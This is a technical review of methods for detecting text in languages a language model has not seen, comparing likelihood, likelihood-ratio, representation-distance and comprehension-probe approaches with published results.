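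Text can be unusual even when its likelihood is high. Ordinary text contains a certain number of surprises, such as names and rare words, so text with far fewer surprises is unusual despite its higher likelihood. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But the coin would produce that sequence only about once in 38,000 attempts, so anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin.

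An operator can allow for this by flagging unusually low perplexities as well as unusually high ones. This would catch a row of repeated letters and the unseen script in the example above, which had a perplexity of 4.5. It would still miss an unseen language whose perplexity fell within the normal range.

Image models have the same problem, often giving unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) attribute this to properties of raw images rather than to likelihood itself. When they computed likelihoods from a pretrained model's internal representations instead of from pixels, detection was on par with the best existing methods.

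### Comparing the model with a reference

A likelihood ratio corrects for text that is easy or hard for any model to predict. If both models assign high probability to the first two bytes of a Georgian letter, those bytes barely change the ratio. The ratio also has theoretical support, since by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the best possible test compares a text's probability under the true OOD distribution with its probability under the in-distribution one. Nobody knows the true OOD distribution, so a reference model has to stand in for it.

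In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned (further trained) a copy of a pretrained model on the texts they wanted to count as in-distribution, and used the original model as the reference. Many operators already have both models, so they can compute the score without additional training. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists a ratio of this kind among the OOD methods for large language models.

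In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the familiar texts were posts from internet newsgroups and the OOD texts were sentences from film reviews. With Llama 2, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, while the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. Raw likelihood did badly because it falls as a text gets longer, and the newsgroup posts were much longer than the review sentences.

The comparison overstates the ratio's advantage. Raw likelihood did badly largely because the texts differed in length, and dividing by length would have removed most of that problem. The length difference may also have helped the ratio, which is summed over tokens, so a long newsgroup post can accumulate far more evidence that it is familiar than a short film review can.

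Tests on short requests to virtual assistants are more informative because the familiar and OOD requests came from the same datasets. With the smallest Llama 2, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.960 to 0.994 on one dataset, from 0.912 to 0.993 on another and from 0.821 to 0.917 on a third. All these texts were in English.

The ratio sometimes failed on very short inputs. Zhang and colleagues gave general questions to MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the ratio had an AUROC of only 0.13 when computed on the question alone and 0.61 when computed on the model's answer. Many messages to a chatbot are just as short, so an operator might need to generate a reply before deciding whether to show it.

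The method also assumes that the pretrained model has seen the OOD text or text like it. Zhang and colleagues justify this by treating the pretrained model as an estimate of all human language. But if neither model was trained on a language or anything like it, the ratio may be little help in detecting it. Their results on spam text messages, which often contain deliberate misspellings, are consistent with this. Raw likelihood detected the spam better than the ratio did, with an AUROC of 0.960 against 0.866.

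### Finding the languages that fine-tuning added

Isonuma and Titov turn the ratio around to find out what a model learned in fine-tuning. Their contrastive score is

s(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x),

which is high for text that became more probable after fine-tuning. In the experiment with the ten languages, they fine-tuned each model on the mixture of English and foreign text. The contrastive score then picked out the foreign examples with an AUROC of 0.99 on OpenLLaMA and 0.98 on Falcon-RW, where perplexity had failed.

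The contrast helped less with languages than these figures suggest. The fine-tuned model's log-probability alone, with high values treated as a sign of novel text, reached 0.96 and 0.93, probably because byte tokens are easy to predict. The contrast helped more with toxic text, raising OpenLLaMA's AUROC from 0.40 to 0.95.

The score can also help an operator who has the original and fine-tuned models but can't see the fine-tuning data. Isonuma and Titov used it to generate text to which the fine-tuned model assigned a much higher probability than the original did. With OpenLLaMA, 99% of the generated texts were in one of the new languages, compared with 28% under ordinary sampling, but they covered only 5.5 of the ten languages on average. A variant that trains the original model on each generated text, to discourage repeats, covered 8.2, though only 18% of its texts were in a new language.

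A large Llama 3 model labeled the results by choosing among the ten languages and English, and it had to answer "English" for anything else. An operator would not know in advance which languages to list, and would need a broader identifier. The method also finds only languages that fine-tuning added, so it can't detect a language that is missing from both models' data.

### Goldfish as reference models

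To detect a language that the main model has never seen, the reference should be a model that knows it. The single-language Goldfish models mentioned earlier are candidates. There are 1,154 of them, covering 350 languages, each trained on between 5 MB and 1 GB of text. For 215 of the languages, Chang and colleagues found no earlier text-generation model dedicated to that language alone. An operator could compute

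(log q_ℓ(x) − log p(x)) / number of characters,

where q_ℓ is the Goldfish model for language ℓ. Suppose the unseen script in the example has a Goldfish model, and that this model needs 120 nats for the text that cost the main model 450. The score is 3.3 nats per character. If the English Goldfish needs 95 nats for the English text that cost the main model 75, the score is −0.2. Both models read the same text, so the number of bytes per character no longer distorts the comparison.

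Chang and colleagues compared their models with larger multilingual models on FLORES, though they did not test them as OOD detectors. They summed the log-probabilities within each sequence, usually a single sentence, so that differences between tokenizers would not distort the results. They also scored only the second half of each sequence, given the first, because a multilingual model needs some text to identify the language. A detector could do the same with longer messages, since the opening words may get low probabilities simply because the language has changed.

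The Goldfish models have at most 125 million parameters, but they predicted text better than the 4.5-billion-parameter XGLM in 60 of 102 languages and better than the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM in 32 of 46. Even a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, beat BLOOM in 20 of those 46.

The larger models had been trained on all of these languages, so a high ratio does not prove that a language is unseen. For example, only 0.07 MB of BLOOM's 1.61 TB of training data was in Akan, a Ghanaian language with about eight million speakers. A ratio would probably flag Akan, even though it is on BLOOM's list of training languages. An operator who wants to prevent bad replies might find that flag useful, but a researcher auditing the training data would count it as an error.

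Running all 350 Goldfish models on every message would take about as much computation as running a model with 44 billion parameters, or somewhat less because some Goldfish models are smaller. A language identifier could narrow the choice to a few candidates, but the ratio would then be affected whenever the identifier mistook a language for a related one. If it labelled a Francoprovençal message as Ligurian, the Ligurian Goldfish might predict the text no better than the main model, and the message would not be flagged.

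The same could happen with any language that has no Goldfish model. Chang and colleagues left out languages whose only available text was the Bible, and many others have less than 5 MB of public text. Kalamang is very unlikely to have that much. For such languages, an operator who relies on probabilities has to fall back on the main model's negative log-probability per character.

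## Scoring text by the model's internal representations

A language model computes its probabilities from internal vectors, and a score based on those vectors can detect unfamiliar text that a score based on the probabilities misses. Anyone running an open model can read the vectors while the model processes a message, so computing the score takes little extra computation.

The basic method measures how far a new text's vector lies from the vectors of familiar texts. This is fairly simple for a model trained on one language. In a multilingual model, familiar texts can form many separate groups, and a method that ignores this may score text in an unseen language as the most familiar.

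### From a text to a vector and a distance

Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces ten such vectors at each layer. The usual way to get a single vector z for the whole text is to pick a layer and average its token vectors, which is called mean pooling:

z = (1/T) Σ_t h_t,

where h_t is the vector of token t at that layer and T is the number of tokens. The operator does this in advance for several thousand familiar texts, and then for each new message.

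The nearest-neighbour score compares the new vector with every stored one and keeps only the closest match. A common version uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles:

score(z) = −max_i cos(z, z_i),

where z_i is the vector of the i-th stored text. Other versions use ordinary straight-line distance. Neither makes any assumption about how the familiar texts are arranged, but the operator has to store all their vectors and search them for each message.

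Mahalanobis distance summarises the familiar texts by their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely they spread in each direction and how the directions are correlated. Most papers use the squared distance as the score:

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

If the directions are uncorrelated, this is the sum of (z_i − μ_i)² / σ_i², where i now numbers the directions and σ_i is the standard deviation in direction i. A deviation of 6 units from the mean adds 4 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but 144 where it is 0.5. The score is therefore most sensitive to deviations in directions where familiar texts hardly vary.

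Using this distance amounts to fitting a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, because the negative log-probability of z under the Gaussian is half of MD(z) plus a constant. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) defends the Gaussian as making the fewest assumptions for a given mean and covariance, but cites evidence that text vectors are not always Gaussian.

Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a second, background Gaussian, fitted to a broad collection of text:

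RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z).

A positive value means the text fits the background better than it fits the familiar texts. The subtraction has the same purpose as the likelihood ratio, and the same weakness if the background contains nothing like the unseen language.

### One Gaussian for several languages

Suppose a model represents each text as a vector of two numbers and was trained on equal amounts of text in two languages. Texts in one language cluster around (−5, 0) and texts in the other around (5, 0), with a variance of 1 in both directions within each cluster. A single Gaussian fitted to all the texts is centred at (0, 0), where there are hardly any texts. Its vertical variance is 1, but its horizontal variance is 26, because each cluster's centre is 5 from the Gaussian's centre, which adds 5² = 25. The table gives unsquared Mahalanobis distances.

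| Text | Distance from the single Gaussian | Distance from the nearer cluster's own Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen language at (0, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Typical text in a training language, at (5, 0) | 0.98 | 0 |
| Less typical text in the same language, at (5, 2) | 2.23 | 2 |

A single Gaussian gives the unseen language the lowest possible score, so any threshold that flags it also flags every text in the training languages. Yet the unseen language lies 5 from the centre of the nearer cluster, while about 95% of that cluster's texts lie within 2.45 and only about one in 270,000 lies that far away. The score is low because the single Gaussian treats the difference between the two training languages as ordinary variation, and so gives little weight to the direction that separates languages.

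Subtracting the distance to a background distribution does not solve this. At (0, 0), the first term of the relative distance is zero and the subtracted term cannot be negative, so the result is zero or below, which counts as familiar.

Some alternatives to the Gaussian fail too. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (Colombo, Gomes and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with data depth, a measure of how central a point is. The method draws many random directions, finds the share of familiar texts on each side of the new text along each direction, and averages the smaller shares. A text at (0, 0) has half of the familiar texts on each side in every direction, so its depth is 0.5, the maximum, while the centre of a real cluster gets only about 0.26. Colombo and colleagues, who worked with classifiers, avoid this problem by computing depth separately for each class.

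A nearest-neighbour score based on straight-line distance handles the example. With 1,000 stored texts per language, the closest one to (0, 0) would be about 2 units away, while a text near the middle of a cluster would have a neighbour within a few hundredths of a unit. The cosine version is less reliable here because it ignores length. A text at (1, 0) points in the same direction as the cluster at (5, 0), so it would get a nearly perfect similarity score.

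Real text can also fall between clusters. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) computed an average Llama 3.2 1B vector each for Portuguese, Spanish and French, using 400,000 sentences of European Parliament proceedings, each available in all three languages. They then tested 70 strings valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). In most layers, these strings fell between the Portuguese and Spanish clusters.

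A detector should pass such strings, because they are ordinary text in both languages. Measuring distance from the nearest cluster catches the unseen language in the middle, but it could flag some of these strings by mistake. Mean pooling can also cause false alarms. If half the tokens in a message are near (−5, 0) and half are near (5, 0), their average is near (0, 0), so a message that mixes two familiar languages gets about the same vector as the unseen language. Scoring each sentence separately would help when the language changes between sentences.

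### What one Gaussian per language requires

The remedy is to fit a Gaussian to each training language and use a new text's distance from the nearest one as its OOD score. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) describes the same choice for classifiers, which can use the distance to the closest class if the training texts are labelled by class, or to the overall centre if they aren't. For a multilingual model, the classes would be languages.

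*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) fits a model of this kind for a different purpose, to estimate which language a language model's internal vectors represent. At each layer, it fits a mixture of Gaussians, one per candidate language, and uses the posterior, the probability that a vector belongs to each language given that it belongs to one of them. A detector of unseen languages has to use the distance itself, because the posterior, like an identifier's softmax probabilities, assumes that the text is in one of the candidate languages. In the example, a text at (1, 0) is 4 units from the nearer cluster, well outside it, but its posterior for that language is above 99.99% because the other cluster is even further away.

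The first requirement is enough text to estimate a covariance matrix for each language. The matrix can be inverted only if there are more texts than dimensions. Llama 3.2 1B's representations have 2,048 dimensions, so each language needs more than 2,048 texts, and several times as many for a stable estimate. A hundred languages would need over 200,000 texts and a hundred matrices of 4.2 million entries each. Colombo and colleagues point out that the computation needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of the number of dimensions.

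An operator can reduce these demands by using one covariance matrix for all the languages. The operator subtracts each language's mean from the representations of its texts, pools the results and computes the covariance once. Each language then needs only enough text to estimate its mean. A shared matrix gives the exact distances in the two-cluster example, because both clusters have the same shape, but it would be an approximation for real languages.

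The second requirement is correct labels. Suppose that the texts labelled Ligurian include several other languages and form a broad cluster, with a standard deviation of 5 in every direction. A text 10 units from the centre of this cluster would have a Mahalanobis distance of only 2 and would pass as ordinary Ligurian, even if it was far from every other cluster. Language identifiers have the same trash bin problem. If all clusters shared a covariance matrix, Ligurian would no longer have a larger scale than the others, but its texts would increase the scale used for all of them.

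### Tests with new topics in the same language

The best-known tests of these scores on text vary the topic or source but not the language. They provide evidence about pooling, layers and backgrounds, but not about how well the methods detect unseen languages.

In 2022, Ren and colleagues adapted Mahalanobis distance to models that summarise or translate. They averaged the final-layer vectors of each input and each output, then fitted one Gaussian to the input averages and another to the output averages. For summarisation, the in-distribution texts were BBC articles and the background texts came from C4, an English web corpus. The table gives AUROC.

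| OOD texts | Input, Mahalanobis | Input, relative | Output, Mahalanobis | Output, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Subtracting the background helped most with the other news articles, which were closest to the familiar texts. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the vectors of familiar texts from those of background texts. It detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles even better than the relative distance did, with an AUROC of 0.997 on the input. However, its scores for near and far OOD texts were similar, while the relative distance separated the two.

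The relative distance did less well in some tests on translation from English to French. Computed on the input, it had an AUROC of 0.969 for film subtitles and 0.957 for the Koran, but only 0.389 for legal texts, which means it usually rated legal texts as more familiar than in-distribution texts. Ren and colleagues found that the legal texts shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other OOD set. All the inputs in both tasks were English, so the study did not test unseen languages.

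### Choosing or combining layers

Ren and colleagues used only the final layer, a common choice that later work questioned. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) computed scores at every layer of text classifiers such as BERT and found that the last was rarely the best. Which layer was best depended on the OOD data, which an operator doesn't have in advance. The paper therefore combines all the layers:

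1. Compute the text's vector at each layer.
2. Score each vector against the familiar texts of each class.
3. For each class, compare the resulting list of scores, one per layer, with the lists that familiar texts produce, using an outlier detector.
4. Take the lowest result over the classes as the OOD score, because a familiar text should fit at least one class.

Cosine scores need no classes, so for them the method uses a single list and skips the last step.

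The paper tested this on a new benchmark, MILTOOD-C, which has over 180 pairs of familiar and OOD datasets in English, French, German and Spanish. With cosine similarity at the last layer, the average AUROC was 0.92 and the average FPR95 was 22%. Using data depth to combine the cosine scores from all layers raised AUROC to 0.99 and lowered FPR95 to 2%. This was the best of many combinations tested, so the gain on new data might be smaller. With Mahalanobis distance, the best combination raised AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.94, and averaging the distances over the layers lowered it to 0.74, so the benefit depends heavily on how the layers are combined.

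MILTOOD-C repeats the test in four languages, but the familiar and OOD texts in each pair differ in topic or task, not in language. The researchers left out changes of language, which in a footnote they describe as "easily detected with all the methods considered". The footnote gives no figures, and results from Darrin and colleagues' Mahalanobis baseline suggest that detection is harder in a multilingual model. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.92 for wrong-language input to bilingual translation models but only 0.66 for German input to BLOOMZ.

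### Learning which tokens to weigh

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that averaging token vectors loses information. In the paper's toy example, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so no score computed from them separates the two kinds of text, although any single token would be enough to identify which kind it came from.

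AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a set of vectors w_j from familiar texts, and each gives token t the weight

a_t = exp(β w_jᵀh_t) / Σ_s exp(β w_jᵀh_s),

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the text and β controls how strongly the weights favour some tokens over others. If β is zero, all tokens count equally, and with as many vectors w_j as dimensions the method reduces to Mahalanobis distance. The OOD score is

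d² = Σ_j (w_jᵀz_j − w_jᵀμ_j)²,

where z_j is the text's weighted average under w_j and μ_j is the corresponding average over all the familiar texts.

Hofmann and colleagues repeated much of Ren and colleagues' experiment. They treat ordinary texts as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD texts wrongly accepted as ordinary. On summarisation, FPR95 was 4.67% for AP-OOD, compared with 27.84% for Deep SVDD, a method that trains a small network to map familiar texts close to a single point. The weighting was essential to this result. In a separate comparison of settings, FPR95 was 58.64% with β at zero and 3.96% with β at 0.25.

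On English-French translation, the share of OOD texts that went undetected fell only from 77.08% with perplexity to 70.37%. The researchers suggest that perplexity is more competitive in translation because a source sentence has few acceptable translations, so uncertainty about the output is more likely to indicate a problem than it is in summarization, where many wordings are acceptable.

AP-OOD also did best with Pythia-160M, a small model of the same general type as today's chat models. Its average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.78 for perplexity and 0.68 for Mahalanobis distance. The OOD texts included clinical notes, company reports and tweets. Pythia's training data covers many kinds of text, which may be one reason the single Gaussian used in Mahalanobis distance did worse than perplexity.

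In all these text experiments, the OOD data differ from the familiar data in topic or source, not in language. AP-OOD also doesn't solve the two-cluster problem. It changes how a text's tokens are combined, but it still compares every text, whatever its language, with the same reference value μ_j for each learned vector. An operator could train a separate AP-OOD detector for each training language and take the lowest score, but nobody has reported trying this.

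### Unseen dialects in recorded speech

The closest published test of these methods on new language varieties uses speech recordings. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Dialect Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, Das, Vadi and colleagues (2023) trained the speech model wav2vec 2.0 to recognise four British dialect groups (Southern, Northern, Welsh and Scottish). The unseen dialects were Indian, American, Nigerian and Australian English. A second experiment used Argentinian, Peruvian, Colombian and Chilean Spanish as the known dialects and Venezuelan and Puerto Rican Spanish as the unseen ones.

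The researchers computed each recording's Mahalanobis distance from the known recordings at each of the model's 12 layers. They then applied a nearest-neighbour method to the vector of 12 distances to decide whether the recording was unusual. This reached an AUROC of 0.96 for English and 0.80 for Spanish, compared with 0.78 and 0.75 for a standard Mahalanobis baseline.

The English result is probably too optimistic. All the known English dialects came from one collection of recordings and all the unseen ones from two others, so the detector may have picked up differences in recording conditions. All the Spanish recordings came from a single collection, so the 0.80 figure is more trustworthy. Neither result applies directly to text, because an accent is audible even when two speakers read the same sentence, but it doesn't appear in writing. The experiments do support combining layers, this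 time to detect a change of dialect instead of topic.

### When training pulls languages together

Multilingual training tends to give sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever their language, which helps a model apply what it has learned in one language to another. If this extends to an unseen language, the vectors of its texts may lie among those of familiar texts. All these methods could then miss such texts, because they assume that an unseen language produces unusual vectors.

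In *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Lopo, Habibi and colleagues (2025) measured how much information about language remains at different layers. They compared Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model, with LaBSE, a model trained specifically to give a sentence and its translations similar vectors. They tried to identify the language of FLORES-200 sentences from each layer's vectors, using either the nearest labelled sentences or a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the vectors. The table gives the F1 scores.

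| Model | Method | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | Nearest neighbours | 88 | 79 | 4 |
| LaBSE | Linear probe | 95 | 94 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Nearest neighbours | 84 | 55 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Linear probe | 94 | 92 | 92 |

The objection is serious for nearest-neighbour scores. A sentence's neighbours in LaBSE's last layer give almost no information about its language. Qwen's representations of different languages are most alike in the middle layers, where the average cosine similarity between translations was 0.92, compared with 0.59 in the first layer and 0.38 in the last. The last layer of a model like LaBSE and the middle layers of a model like Qwen are therefore poor choices for detecting new languages, at least with this kind of score.

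The linear probe lost much less, so information about language was still present even where the neighbours no longer reflected it. Suppose that texts within a language vary by meaning in one direction, with a standard deviation of 10, and vary in a second direction with a standard deviation of only 0.1. If two languages differ by 1 unit in the second direction, they are ten standard deviations apart there, but straight-line distances still depend almost entirely on meaning. Mahalanobis distance would detect this gap if the covariance measures variation within languages. A single Gaussian fitted to all the languages together would again treat the gap as ordinary variation.

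Other studies disagree about how much information about language the middle layers lose. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) trained a classifier on the vector of one random token per sentence and found that this information declined in the middle layers and remained strong in the final ones. Martins and Dunn found that 98% or 99% of sentences were closest to the average of their own language in the first, middle and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B. Their task was easier because it involved only three languages and averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, which gives more clues than one token. The loss may therefore matter most for short messages and for models that cover many similar languages.

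These experiments all used languages for which the researchers had labelled examples. A probe can find the direction that separates Spanish from Portuguese because it was trained on both, but a detector has no examples of an unseen language from which to learn the direction that distinguishes it. Separating known languages well is necessary for this kind of detection, but it doesn't guarantee that an unseen language will fall outside every cluster.

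The first layers are a reasonable choice for detecting novelty, but their vectors still depend mostly on which tokens a text contains, so averaging them is similar to what a fastText identifier does with n-grams. Kalamang words such as *ma* and *na* would pull the average towards Italian and Polish. The last layer is used to predict the next token, so it must encode which language to continue in. If the model mistakes an unseen language for a familiar relative, the text may end up in the relative's cluster. Combining distances from several layers, as in the dialect study, would avoid depending on any one of them, though nobody has yet tested this on text in unseen languages.

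So far there is only weak evidence that a model can partly understand an unseen language when it lies close to familiar ones. If it could, failing to detect such a language would matter less. Lopo and colleagues compared the similarity of two languages' vectors with how well each model transferred a task from one to the other. Across four datasets, the correlation averaged 0.12 for LaBSE and 0.16 for Qwen, and on one dataset Qwen's was negative. An operator who wants to know whether the model understands a message will have to test that directly.

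## Testing comprehension without labelled data

Scores based on a model's probabilities or internal vectors measure whether a text looks unusual. An operator may care more about whether the model understands the language, which the Mirandese example suggested is a different question.

The obvious way to test whether a model understands a language is to give it an exam with an answer key, but few languages have one. *Detecting Languages Unintelligible to Multilingual Models through Local Structure Probes* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that only 72 languages have even a small set of labelled datasets. Asking the model which languages it understands gives unstable answers. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need only text in the language or, in some cases, translations or unanswered exam questions.

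These tests use a hundred or more texts to assess whether a model understands a language, so they cannot be applied to a single message. An operator would run them in advance, repeat them for each new model release, and store the results in a table. A language identifier would then label each message, and the operator's software would look up the result for that language. If the identifier chose the wrong language, the software would retrieve the wrong result.

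### Swapping neighbouring characters

Clouâtre and colleagues started from the idea that scrambling a text should change how a model represents it, if the model understood the text in the first place. Their probe works as follows:

1. Collect 1,000 different texts in the language and make a copy of them.
2. Scramble the copy by swapping neighbouring characters at a fixed rate. Do this separately at 12 rates, from 2.5% to 45%.
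3. At each rate, measure how many of the original pairs of adjacent characters survive. One swap turns *koyet* into *kyoet*, which keeps only *et* of the four pairs *ko*, *oy*, *ye* and *et*.
4. Compute a vector for every text by averaging the model's final-layer token vectors, and measure how well each scrambled text still matches its own original among the 1,000.
5. Compute the correlation, over the 12 rates, between the surviving pairs and the quality of the matches.

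The researchers call this correlation monolingual local sensitivity. It is close to 1 when the matches get worse in step with the damage. A low value suggests the model was not using letter order, and so probably did not understand the text.

The printed pseudocode for the probe reverses the two outcomes of its random draw, so anyone reimplementing it should follow the written description instead. At a rate of 2.5%, the probe should swap about one character in 40 with its neighbour, but the pseudocode moves one character past an average of 39 others before leaving it in place.

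To support the idea, Clouâtre and colleagues first scrambled the test texts of seven labelled tasks covering 44 languages. The average score fell as fewer character pairs survived, with a correlation of 0.99. They tested mBERT, XLM-R and Canine, which are all encoders (models that turn text into vectors and don't write replies). Canine reads single characters, so its results could not come merely from swaps breaking familiar tokens into unfamiliar ones.

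The main experiment covered 350 languages, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each, consisting of a sentence and its English translation. Since most of the languages had no labelled tasks, the researchers used closeness to English as their measure of understanding. For each pair, they computed

z = (similarity to its own translation − average similarity to the other texts) / standard deviation of those similarities,

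and averaged the result over the language. A score of 0 means that the model places a sentence no closer to its translation than to an unrelated English sentence.

No language with a sensitivity under 0.99 reached a similarity score of 0.8. That is a modest standard, because at 0.8 about 21% of unrelated sentences would still be closer than the right one if the similarities follow a bell curve. The languages with the lowest sensitivity included Coptic, Inuktitut, Lao, Yoruba, Khmer and Sinhala. XLM-R was trained on Lao, Khmer and Sinhala, and mBERT on Yoruba, so the probe can also flag languages that a model saw in training.

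Clouâtre and colleagues call it encouraging that only 23 of the 350 languages scored below 0.10. But at a score of 0.10, about 46% of unrelated sentences are closer to the original sentence than its translation is, compared with 50% by chance. With 1,000 pairs, a score of 0.10 is unlikely to be luck, but shared names, numbers and punctuation could produce it without any understanding.

The probe's main weakness is its low recall. Many poorly understood languages also had a sensitivity above 0.99, so a pass is only weak evidence of comprehension, although a flag is still informative. This may be partly because the probe uses a correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, whatever its slope. The correlation is 1 if correct matches fall steadily from 100% to 40% as the scrambling increases, but it is also 1 if they fall steadily from 100% to 97%, even though the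 scrambling then has little effect on the model.

The cutoff of 0.99 also leaves little margin. The 16 languages with the lowest values all lie between 0.973 and 0.987, apart from Khmer, whose printed value of 0.73 looks like a misprint for about 0.98. Clouâtre and colleagues chose the cutoff using the same 350 languages on which they report its success, so it would need checking on other languages before an operator relied on it.

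### Scrambled text in generative models

The encoders in that study are much weaker than today's generative models, which can often repair scrambled text. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 English sentences in which the letters of every word were completely scrambled. Its corrections reduced the edit distance (the number of single-character changes separating the text from the original) by 95%.

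*Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) traced the repair of scrambled words through the layers of three Llama models. It scrambled the inner letters of long English words, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp", for example, and compared the vectors of the original and scrambled words at each layer. In the first layer, the two vectors were unrelated. By the last layer, they were nearly identical if a quarter of the inner letters had been scrambled, and had a similarity of about 0.5 if all of them had. Removing the rest of the sentence made little difference, so the models were recovering the words mainly from their letters.

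English may be an easy case for restoring scrambled words. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) found that few English words become identical when their inner letters are scrambled, and those that do, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in different contexts. Still, the results undermine the assumption behind the probe, because in these models a vector that barely moves can mean that the model has learned the word well enough to restore it.

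A model that repairs light damage but fails under heavy damage would also produce a curve rather than a straight line. Suppose the share of correct matches over five equal steps of damage was 100%, 100%, 98%, 90% and 70%. The correlation would be 0.87, and the probe would flag a language that the model handles well.

Tests with typing errors suggest the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that imitates slips on each language's keyboard and tested 18 open models on tasks with known answers. The table shows the average score on clean text for eight languages and the relative drop in score when the program put errors into 10% of the words.

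| Language | Gemma, clean | Loss | Qwen, clean | Loss | OLMo, clean | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.4 | −2.0% | 62.3 | 5.6% | 57.5 | 3.0% |
| German | 53.0 | 1.5% | 52.9 | 4.0% | 40.9 | 6.4% |
| French | 53.6 | 2.8% | 54.8 | 3.3% | 46.3 | 6.3% |
| Greek | 55.3 | −0.2% | 47.6 | 6.5% | 39.1 | 5.1% |
| Russian | 57.3 | 11.9% | 55.0 | 4.7% | 41.9 | 15.8% |
| Arabic | 51.3 | 9.7% | 47.2 | 5.5% | 30.6 | 6.9% |
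| Hindi | 45.6 | 9.4% | 41.0 | 10.0% | 26.9 | 8.6% |
| Bengali | 47.3 | 10.6% | 38.3 | 17.5% | 20.3 | 5.9% |

Gemma lost none of its score in English but about a tenth of it in Bengali, the opposite of what we would expect if insensitivity meant a lack of understanding. The pattern is not fully consistent, since Qwen lost slightly more in English than in Russian. The mix of tasks also differed between languages, so small differences mean little.

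OLMo, which was trained mainly on English, shows why sensitivity is hard to interpret. Typing errors lowered its score by 1.7 points in English and 1.2 in Bengali, but by 6.6 in Russian. The drop in English was probably small because OLMo could understand the text despite the errors, and the drop in Bengali because its score there was already too low to fall much further. If sensitivity is highest in languages a model knows only moderately well, an operator cannot tell from a low value alone whether the model knows a language well or hardly at all.

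None of these studies runs the 2022 probe itself on a generative model. An operator trying it should include languages that the model certainly handles well, and compare the size of the drift at each layer as well as the correlation.

### Choosing the grammatical sentence

A newer kind of perturbation changes one word to make a sentence ungrammatical. A model passes if it gives "The boys walk" a higher probability than "The boys walks". Guessing would score 50%, which provides a clear baseline that the character-swapping probe lacks. Comparing two nearly identical sentences also avoids most of the problems that differences in tokenization and script cause for raw perplexity.

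*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 128,000 such pairs in 101 languages, all built automatically. The software finds a subject and its verb in a sentence, changes the verb's number, person or gender, and keeps the pair only if the language doesn't clearly allow both forms. This last step matters in Turkish, where the verb was singular 84% of the time when a plural subject came before it, so a model that gives the singular a higher probability isn't wrong.

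The test needs no answer key for the model's replies, but the software relies on sentences whose grammar linguists have already marked up and on tables of word forms. A language with only raw text therefore cannot be added this way.

*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, October 2026) applies the test to six families of open models. It groups the languages by their number of tokens in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, because the models' developers had not released their training data. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model in each family, before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

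| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| Over 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |

Scores varied widely between languages in the first group, with a standard deviation of around 20 points for every model. Before post-training, each model scored at or below chance in eight to ten of the 101 languages. The results for individual languages are more useful to an operator than the group average, although languages with little text have fewer test pairs, which makes their scores less certain.

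Post-training lowered accuracy in every model family, with the largest drop in Gemma 4, from 85.6% to 76.1%. The comparison is not exact, because Chen and Jumelet scored the original models on plain sentences and the post-trained ones on sentences inside a chat format. Whatever caused the drop, an operator should test the version that people will use, in the format it will receive.

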